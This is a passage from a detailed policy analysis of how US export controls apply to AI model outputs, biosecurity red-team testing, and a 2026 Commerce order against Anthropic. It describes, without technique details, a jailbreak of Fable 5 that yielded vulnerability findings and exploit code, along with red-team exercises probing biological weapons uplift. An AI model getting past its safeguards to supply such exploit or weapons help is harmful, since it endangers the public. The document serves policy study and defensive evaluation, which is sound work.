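The engineer fits that definition poorly because she is outside the United States and is the recipient whose access creates the need for a license. Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that developed and deployed the model. The company decides who may have an account, which questions the model refuses and how the filters work. Its control is imperfect, but nobody else in the United States has more. The ITAR do not define "exporter" but use the word for whoever controls the export and must get authorization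 for it.

The best authority against this view is BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing. DeButts (2014), summarizing BIS's cloud opinions, says a provider "is not the exporter of any transfers of technology or software" that the user initiates. A prompt looks like a user-initiated request. One question in the 2009 opinion, according to Kelley Drye's *Exporting into the Cloud*, was whether a provider exports the "derivative data" that results from using its computers. An AI company could argue that its model is just a program, the prompt is the customer's data, and the answer is derived from that data.

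The facts behind the opinion make that comparison doubtful. BIS (2009) described a service in which customers stored data or ran "pre-determined programs using data provided by the customer". But if an engineer asks a model for a design in a twenty-word prompt, nearly all the technical content comes from the model. The developer put that content there by training the model, even if unknowingly.

Lawyers who wrote about the cloud opinions recognized a similar limit before chatbots became an export-control problem. An article on cloud compliance in the National Law Review warned that a deemed export may occur if a service for foreign nationals includes "the provision of technical data or technical assistance". BIS's 2011 opinion cleared cloud providers to employ foreign network administrators but, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013), specifically did not address a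 provider's release of controlled technology to any other foreign national.

The institute therefore has the better argument when the model supplies the controlled content. A provider should still be able to rely on the cloud opinions when the user supplies it. If an American company uploads its own controlled drawings, asks a model to tidy the labels, and sends the result to a supplier in Brazil, the company is the exporter. Many real exchanges would mix the two cases, with a user uploading a partial design and the model completing it.

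An intermediary complicates matters further. If a Texas software firm builds an engineering assistant on a California laboratory's model and sells it abroad, the firm chooses the customers, but the laboratory runs the model that writes the answers. The institute limits its conclusion to cases in which one company both develops and deploys a closed model. A related article, *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), says that responsibility could fall on the "developer or deployer" but does not specify which. The institute also leaves aside open-weight models, which a user abroad can download and run on a local computer, so that the developer sends no answer to anyone.

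### Whether recombined public facts remain public

Developers train frontier models largely on public text, so a provider's natural defense is that the outputs are public too. Just Security says many outputs would probably qualify for the EAR's "published" exclusion or the ITAR's "public domain" exclusion, but gives three reasons why some would not.

Most importantly, a model can produce information that appears in none of its sources, either by combining details from scattered documents or by working out a new result. The article quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who describes such models as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". Bloomfield and colleagues make the same point about biology, where new combinations drawn entirely from public data "may constitute new controlled information".

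Another reason is that the ITAR recognize fewer channels of publication than the EAR. A model that repeated a web page word for word could therefore be giving out information that the Commerce Department treats as published and the State Department treats as technical data.

The last reason, that a chatbot's reply to one user is not a publication, is true but matters only if the reply contains something new. A librarian who privately sends a foreign reader a published article has exported nothing controlled, because the content was already public. This reason therefore depends on the argument about synthesis.

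A provider can respond to the institute that the exclusions protect information, regardless of the document it appears in. If every fact in an answer is public, so is all the information in it, and the model has only saved the user the work of finding it. A foreign student could lawfully read the same twenty papers and write the same summary. A professor who wrote a literature review for that student would not expect to need a license. If recombination alone could create controlled information, much ordinary technical teaching and writing might require a license whenever a foreigner was in the audience.

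Constitutional law gives this argument some support. The Harvard Law Review essay says that the EAR exclusion broadly reflects First Amendment values of free access to information. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that the First Amendment may provide some protection for model outputs. A court that wanted to avoid a constitutional question would have reason to read the exclusions generously.

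The difficulty with the provider's argument is that engineering consists largely of choosing and combining. Suppose twenty public papers each describe a different coating, but none shows which two will hold together on a hot turbine blade. If a model picks the right pair and calculates the thickness, the user gets information that someone with all twenty papers would still have to work out. A sensible test is whether a competent reader who has the sources would learn anything necessary from the answer. Under that test, summaries and translations would usually remain public, but new calculations and design choices often would not.

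Nothing in the sources that make the argument shows that BIS or the State Department has endorsed such a test, and it would leave many disputes about what a competent reader would find obvious. It would also be hard for a provider to apply. Because training blends an enormous number of documents, the provider usually cannot trace an answer to the documents it came from, and may be unable to prove that the answer was public even when it was.

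### What a provider would have to know

The legal result depends on who receives the answer as well as on its content. Suppose a model writes a page explaining how to make a component of an advanced machine tool, and the page qualifies as controlled technology under the EAR. Three people, matching the three recipients in the institute's example, ask the same question and receive the same page.

The first is a Canadian citizen in Toronto. Sending the page to her is an ordinary export to Canada and may need no license. The second is a South African engineer working in Houston on a temporary visa. Showing him the page is a deemed export to South Africa, even though the page never leaves the United States. The provider has to check whether this technology needs a license for South Africa and whether an exception applies, and may have to withhold the page until BIS decides. The third is a Russian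 citizen in Moscow, and the law may forbid sending him the page.

Small changes to the facts would alter these results. The engineer in Houston could read the page freely if they had a green card. If the component belonged to a weapon on the Munitions List, the provider might need permission even for an export to Toronto. The ITAR require authorization for virtually any export of technical data to a foreign person, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, although some exemptions exist for Canada, Britain and Australia.

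The provider can see very little of this. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique of the June 2026 order by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, says that users registered for Anthropic's models with an email address and a form that did not ask their nationality. The company could also see an internet address, but the man in Moscow can use a commercial virtual private network to appear to be in Toronto. Even perfect identity checks would not stop an American from asking the question and forwarding the reply. In that case the American would be a more obvious exporter than the provider.

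Classifying the page is just as difficult, because a chatbot's user expects a reply in seconds and an expert may need hours. Automation might help. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tested language models on classifying goods for export, a routine task at BIS. Its *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* calls the preliminary results promising but says the models need further tests with more realistic inputs and a wider variety of items. A chatbot's answer would probably be harder to classify than a product, because a product usually comes with a specification and a known purpose. The classifier would also have to decide whether the answer was already public.

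Even a very accurate filter would make many mistakes. Suppose a provider's model gives 100 million answers a day, of which 100 contain controlled information. A filter that catches 99 percent of controlled answers and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others would stop 99 of the 100, but it would also block about a million harmless answers. If the one it missed each day went to someone who needed a license, the provider would commit 365 violations a year. These figures are invented, but any large service with rare controlled answers would face the same trade-off between blocking harmless answers and missing controlled ones.

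Blocking whole subjects would be simpler, but it would make a model much less useful to researchers and companies, because the EAR and the ITAR together cover parts of aerospace, advanced manufacturing, computing and many other fields. According to Just Security, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot face no comparable restrictions. The EAR allow BIS to relax a control when a comparable item is available abroad, but BIS assesses such claims item by item. That procedure does not fit a foreign model that can answer questions about thousands of controlled items.

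The problem is more manageable inside a laboratory, because an employer knows its staff and can log what they ask the model, usually as part of a technology control plan. Safety testers are a special case, since their job may be to try to elicit controlled answers.

### The institute's proposal and the agencies' response

The institute wants the government to concentrate on the most security-sensitive outputs. In a Just Security article that draws on a longer paper by the institute, Khawam and Schnabel propose strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for broader categories of dual-use items. They think zero failures across all controlled information would be unachievable. Under their proposal, BIS and DDTC would rely on the defense and intelligence agencies to help decide which outputs matter most, and on the National Institute of Standards and Technology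 for technical expertise. The two agencies would also consider whether foreign models could provide the same help, and give developers incentives to strengthen their internal controls.

This is a sensible way to address the filtering problem, because a filter aimed at a few dangerous subjects would block far fewer harmless answers than one covering every entry on the control lists. But changing the agencies' expectations would not by itself remove the strict civil liability for unlicensed exports. A developer that met the expectations and still released a controlled answer would need a formal exception, or at least a reliable promise of leniency. The agencies would also have to decide how much to publish. The control lists are already public, but detailed guidance about which answers worry officials could show adversaries where American models are most useful, and the institute kept its test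 categories secret because of the same danger.

The Commerce Department's main action on model access after the article appeared, the June 2026 order, did not adopt the output theory. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: the power under ECRA to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a section of the EAR that lets BIS require a license for specified exports. The letter restricted two whole models without identifying any controlled answer, so other developers could not learn from it which outputs would need a license.

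Days after the order, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* urged the Commerce Department to explain publicly what threat it was addressing and whether other models might face similar restrictions. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. In a later article on vetting, the institute still asked for a published framework, arguing that laboratories should not have to infer the rules from letters to individual companies.

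Any such framework would need the State Department's agreement as well as Commerce's. Just Security points out that a laboratory cannot always know in advance whether an answer will be technology under the EAR or technical data under the ITAR. For a Chinese employee, BIS might grant a license under the EAR, but the State Department has a policy of denying licenses under the ITAR. The institute's tests concerned the ITAR, which the State Department administers, so even a clear statement from BIS would not establish whether the answers in those tests were controlled.

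## Biological and chemical outputs, and the testing of models for them

Testing whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon requires someone to ask it and read the answer. If the model explains, and the reader is a foreign person, the test itself may be an unlicensed export. Bloomfield and colleagues described this conflict in December 2025 in *Lawfare*, an online publication on national security law, arguing that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger because they discourage AI laboratories from testing their models thoroughly.

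Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, often from Canada, Britain or the European Union. An export license can take a month or more, while competition pushes laboratories to finish their tests in weeks. A laboratory can delay its model, restrict testing to US persons and lose some of the best testers, or go ahead without a license and risk civil and criminal penalties.

### The biological and chemical information that the rules cover

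*Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to three entries on the EAR's Commerce Control List. Entries 1C351 and 1C353 cover pathogens and their genetic material, and 1E001 covers the technology, or knowledge, for developing or producing them. A model supplies information, so 1E001 matters most to its testers.

Category XIV of the US Munitions List, part of the State Department's ITAR, covers chemical and biological agents specifically designed or modified for military use, along with related technical data. A conversation that begins with producing a listed pathogen and turns to adapting it as a weapon could therefore pass from the Commerce Department's rules to the State Department's.

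The exclusions for public information usually don't cover a laboratory's confidential test results.

The EAR are fairly lenient toward allies. They allow certain biological technology to be shared without a license with nationals of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items. An exception called GOV also covers some transfers to foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefense. The ITAR are much less lenient. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude information about biological agents, so even testers from these countries need authorization. The agencies that administer the EAR and the ITAR can both issue multiyear authorizations for named recipients, so a laboratory would not have to apply before every test.

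The EAR also forbid US persons, wherever they are, to provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. An American tester who gets a model to describe part of that process might worry that she has broken this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think she has not, because she is trying to prevent misuse, but they want BIS to confirm this.

### One test, step by step

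Suppose a California laboratory is testing an unreleased model. The team leader is an American in San Francisco. A Canadian virologist works beside her, a Singaporean biologist works in Boston on a temporary visa, and a British chemist logs in from London.

The first possible release is in the prompts. A short question reveals nothing, but testers also write long tasks with background material and sample solutions. If the American puts unpublished production details into a draft, showing it to the Canadian could be a deemed export to Canada, and emailing it to London could be an ordinary export to Britain. A prompt that the Canadian writes from her own knowledge contains nothing new to her, so typing it into the model releases nothing to her.

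The model's answers cause the most difficulty because nobody can classify them before the model writes them. Any controlled text that a foreign tester reads is a release, so the laboratory needs any license before testing, even though the license will matter only if the model gives a dangerous answer.

Scoring notes can reveal more than the model's answers. A mark of three out of five discloses nothing useful, but if the model gets a step wrong and the American writes a note explaining the correct one, the note may contain controlled technology even though the model's answer was useless. In that case, the laboratory would be releasing the technology to the Singaporean when he read the note.

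The final report collects the answers and notes, and each foreign person who reads it is another recipient. A summary that gives only the overall result is probably harmless, but an appendix that reproduces the worst answers is not. An unopened report is less of a concern under the EAR than under the ITAR, whose wording about enabling access is looser. The engineers who build the model's safeguards may then need examples of dangerous answers, and some of those engineers may also be foreign persons.

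If the information falls under the EAR, the Canadian and British testers may need no license because their countries belong to the Australia Group, but the Singaporean tester may need one because Singapore is not a member. If the information falls under the ITAR, all three need authorization. The State Department would normally refuse authorization for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests excluding them from work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, while letting them use the model for other work.

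The laboratory could ask its foreign experts to write the questions and let only US persons read the model's answers. That would avoid many releases, but the experts could not then judge whether an answer would work, which is often why they were hired. Automated scoring has a similar weakness, because an expert still has to check the scores against some of the answers.

### Proposed remedies and the agencies' response

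Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department's DDTC to publish guidance on which licenses suit safety testing and to promise quick decisions on applications. They also propose a narrow exception under each agency's rules for approved organizations. Those organizations might have to screen their staff, use foreign testers only from low-risk countries, keep records and accept audits. The same arrangement would cover chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which laboratories usually run at the same time.

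In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer made a broader request in a letter to the White House science office (Lehane, 2025). He proposed general authorizations for exports and deemed exports in safety work, or confirmation that such work needs no authorization. The testers would be "vetted personnel", but the letter set no limit on their nationality. OpenAI has a commercial interest in filing fewer license applications, and Lehane gave no figures for delays or abandoned tests. The letter does show that a major developer considered the rules an obstacle.

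Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) did not raise export controls in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, which they wrote for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in response to the same consultation. They wanted the government to accredit private biosecurity evaluators because federal testers could not handle a large number of models. Their proposal would make the testing conflict more common, since more outside evaluators would read the models' answers.

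Neither agency appears to have answered the request for a testing exemption. BIS described its November 2026 rule as a measure on remote access to chips and did not mention model testing. A laboratory can ask BIS for an advisory opinion before it starts testing, but BIS warns that the opinion does not commit it to issuing a license later. While the June 2026 order was in force, a foreign tester would have needed a license just to use Mythos 5.

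The controls also give developers an incentive to test for controlled answers before release, because they could be liable for those answers. Removing all liability would weaken that incentive. A narrow exception for testers seems better, because a laboratory can identify and supervise a few foreign experts.

### What novices gained in the laboratory

Dangerous-looking answers matter less if people cannot use them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google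 DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) did, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

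So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could have been anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. On this analysis, the probability that the models helped at all was about 86 percent. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached the step. The trial therefore gives some evidence of a modest benefit and makes a very large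 one unlikely, at least for novices using those models.

Experts had expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts for the core tasks were 27 percent with models and 12 percent without.

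Models had done far better on written tests. According to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose researcher helped run the trial, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The model group could use o3, but the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to recognize a wrong answer, though the trial did not test this directly. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

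Models help novices much more with work done on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models outperformed experts as well as people with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, puts the novices' accuracy at 4.16 times that of the internet-only group. Both this result and the laboratory trial's can be true, because a person can get an analysis right on screen and still be unable to carry out the experiment.

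In one respect, the laboratory trial probably overstates how close a beginner could come to making a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project. It may understate the help now available, since newer models are more capable and users have had more practice. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

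Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared novices using Reflection's Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Both groups wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so it is safer to say only that the trial detected no such help. The comparison is still useful for export policy because it bears on whether foreign models already offer the same help. Reflection was in the early stages of laboratory trials, and there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

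### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Developers also judge for themselves how dangerous a model is. Anthropic bases its safeguards on two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to design and deploy a new weapon.

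In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the report it published with the two models, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. The company said this was partly a precaution, because it was hard to be fully confident whether the model passed the threshold. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called that judgment "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models.

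The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, three general microbiologists and three specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic took the results as a sign that the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge. Six teams are too few to settle whether that is right, and because every team used the model, the exercise did not directly measure what they could have done without it.

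Anthropic also ran exercises on harmful scenarios. Five three-person teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced model user, reported that the model gave them moderate to high help on most parts of the work. Close examination found critical gaps in every plan. In a chemical trial, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. The model helped, but it made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones. Nobody tested the biological designs in a laboratory, so Anthropic could not directly establish whether they would have worked.

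Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 mainly because the model rarely produced original approaches and had poor judgment about long projects. It sometimes carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic later gave the same classification, CB-1, to Opus 5 in July and to Mythos 5.1 in September, though it acknowledged some uncertainty about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1.

These thresholds have no force in export law. A model well below CB-1 could still give a foreign user a controlled fact, and a model near CB-2 could help a weapons team in ways the control lists do not cover, such as by organizing its work. Officials can use a system card to identify which models deserve attention, but it does not give providers a way to determine which answers need a license.

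### Help to a state program

Export law mainly targets foreign governments and the organizations that supply them. In addition to controls on listed items, it has what CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes as catch-all controls, which forbid knowingly helping foreign weapons programs with any type of US-origin item. A provider that knew it was serving such a program would be breaking the law regardless of what the model produced. But a program could open an account under a false name, and the provider would not know whom it was serving.

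The trial of novices is weak evidence of what a state would gain. A government laboratory has trained staff, equipment and time, so it already has most of what the participants lacked. But its staff could also use a model better, so they might gain more from it even if novices gain little. Among Anthropic's chemical testers, those with more expertise got more from Mythos 5, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even basic university training may help people ask more precise questions and judge the replies.

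But an established biological program, like an established missile program, may need the help less. A program with competent biologists but few specialists would have more to gain, and CB-2 describes that case best. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success. Anthropic is judging from small exercises, because nobody outside a weapons program can run a realistic trial of one.

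If that judgment is right, screening answers will not be enough. Anthropic put new biological classifiers on Fable 5 and limited access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities to vetted users, but said that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting those capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Filters on a provider's servers would not stop a state that had the weights. Anthropic did not think that such states were prioritizing such an attempt.

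MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, wanted better evidence for the CB-2 judgment. It found that the newest automated CB-2 test dated from May 2026, and urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, expand its trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. The human trials would need highly qualified biologists and chemists. The better a trial is at drawing out dangerous answers, the more likely a foreign participant is to receive one that requires an export license.

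## The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic on June 12, 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 to the public. Within hours, Anthropic had shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Most of what the public knows about the order comes from reporters who obtained copies of the letters, statements by Anthropic and administration officials, and testimony to Congress in July.

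### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with guardrails against certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic routed those questions to a different model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that use Mythos to find weaknesses in software. Selected companies had been using an earlier version of Mythos since April.

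In principle, a user who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have access to the abilities of Mythos 5, so officials had reason to care about jailbreaks of the public version.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks. Freifeld and Shepardson's Reuters report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cites a person close to the company who said that the government had approved the release. That claim rests on one unnamed source with an interest in the dispute.

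Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The press attributed the report to Amazon within a day of the order, and Anthropic confirmed this on June 30. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

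### The letter of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Bloomberg obtained a copy. Lutnick told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company needed an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport". The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and would last until further notice.

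These terms cover nearly every way a foreigner could get the models. An in-country transfer happens within a foreign country, although some press reports called it a domestic transfer. A deemed reexport is the foreign counterpart of a deemed export. For example, a British company that lawfully holds controlled technology could make a deemed reexport by showing it to an Indian employee in London.

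Lutnick's letter covered foreign destinations as well as foreign people. A Canadian engineer working at Anthropic in San Francisco on a visa would have needed a license to use Fable 5, and so, apparently, would an American on vacation in Paris. An American in Ohio would not have needed one, nor would a green card holder in Texas, although some reports described the order as limiting access to US citizens. Under an ordinary deemed-export control, whether the engineer needed a license would have depended on their country, but the letter made no distinction between Canada and China.

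The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users. Its other models stayed online. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) raises the possibility that a complete shutdown also served a political purpose. Anthropic might have been able to keep the models running for a few corporate customers that knew their employees' status. But it could not have verified the nationality of every member of the public who used them in one evening, and it had little reason to guess because civil liability for export violations is strict.

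### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which notifies a company directly that it needs a license. This removes the uncertainty in many end-use controls, which otherwise apply only if the exporter knows, or should know, about a prohibited use. The letter takes effect quickly, without public notice or a comment period, and binds only the company that receives it. Other companies may not know that it exists or whether their own products raise the same concern. According to Rozenshtein, BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

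Mayer Brown, in an article republished by Mondaq, identified two legal grounds in the letter. One is an ECRA provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which covers emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is an EAR provision, 15 CFR 744.22(b), which applies when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Whether these provisions cover a model that users can only query over the internet is disputed.

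The military-intelligence provision explains the one concern Lutnick is known to have stated. Reuters reported that he noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic said the letter lacked specific details. These accounts are compatible if Lutnick named the type of risk the regulation requires but gave no facts to support it.

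He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Under ECRA, a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. If BIS counted each foreign user as a separate violation, the fines for giving a thousand of them access could in theory reach $300 million, even if each had paid only a small subscription.

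BIS had recently shown that it would impose large penalties. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, reported in written testimony to Congress that the agency's total monetary penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). His examples included a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment and a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems over chip design software. None of the cases he listed involved access to a hosted AI model, so they don't show that BIS could have won a case over such access.

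### What each side said

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and former White House AI czar, defended the order in a post on X the next day. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but Amodei said the risk was not serious and refused. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration had acted reluctantly. A senior official made a similar complaint to Fox Business. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) attributes the order to the company's reaction when officials raised their concerns.

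An unnamed official gave a somewhat different explanation in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), published on the day of the order. The official said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, rather than Fable, and that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus, which could happen within weeks. If that was the main purpose, a better safeguard on Fable 5 would not have been enough to end the restrictions, whereas Sacks described a problem that Anthropic could easily fix itself.

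Anthropic disputed the danger and called the order a misunderstanding. In its June 12 statement, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard for recalls to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

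The two sides agree that there was a jailbreak and that Anthropic considered it minor, but they disagree about what the jailbreak made possible. Anthropic gave more detail, but its first statement mentioned only that the model had identified vulnerabilities, while its June 30 account acknowledged that the model had also written exploit code in one case. Anthropic said that every model in its own tests could write the same code. The administration does not appear to have published evidence for the "cyber weapon" description.

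The refusal is harder to assess because Anthropic did not address it in its June 12 statement. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic that Friday. If that was the first contact about the jailbreak, the company had less than a day to investigate before the letter arrived. It may have declined to pull the model that afternoon but been willing to fix any problem after seeing the evidence.

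Some observers suspected the government's motives because of an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied that the export order was connected to this. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. This is evidence that some officials welcomed the order for other reasons, but it does not establish that those reasons caused the order.

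### The reports of Chinese access

On June 13, the news site Semafor published another explanation. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The report relied on one unnamed person for this. It did not identify the group or explain how the group got access, and said it was unclear how the White House had learned of the suspected access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

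In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of a later WIRED report, the White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. Officials did not threaten export controls at that point.

SK Telecom does little business in China, where it had about $1.9 million in revenue and seven employees in 2024. But its parent, SK Group, has affiliates with large interests in Chinese industries, including semiconductors. SK Telecom denied having connections to China, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*.

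By June 26, Semafor was describing the concern as partners "too closely linked to China". That is a weaker claim than its first report, because a Korean company's business ties to China are not evidence that a Chinese group used the model. Anthropic's denial is also compatible with the WIRED account, since officials could have raised concerns about SK Telecom with Anthropic before the jailbreak dispute began.

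The SK Telecom episode is therefore fairly well supported, but the claim that a China-linked group obtained Mythos depends on a single unnamed source. The order would also have been a poor response to that suspicion. SK Telecom joined the program before or around the release of Mythos 5, so it may have been using the April version, and Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. Lutnick could still rely on the military-intelligence provision without proof that anyone in China had used Mythos, because the provision requires only a risk of diversion.

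### The exemption of June 26

Pressure to lift the restrictions came quickly. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The next day, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

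On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the bodies that had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and whether it had sent similar letters to other developers. Commerce does not appear to have answered publicly.

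Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter on June 26, two weeks after the first, addressed to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer. (Mayer Brown's article gives the interval as one week.) Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The license requirement for that model no longer applied to the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, would regain access.

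Deemed-export law usually restricts access by nationality, but the list made foreign workers' access depend on their employer. A foreign engineer at an approved American company could now use Mythos 5 regardless of her nationality. American companies not on the list still needed a license before their foreign staff could use the model.

The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Under its terms, Anthropic's foreign researchers could again work with Mythos 5 but still needed a license for Fable 5, even though it was the same model with more safeguards. Rozenshtein had warned that controls on foreign employees might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The order restricted those employees' access to both models for the first two weeks, and afterward it still restricted their access to Fable 5, the version that the Amazon researchers had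 jailbroken.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" in the models and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organizations "at any time". Companies and governments not on the list, including allied ones, did not know when they would get access.

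### The lifting of June 30

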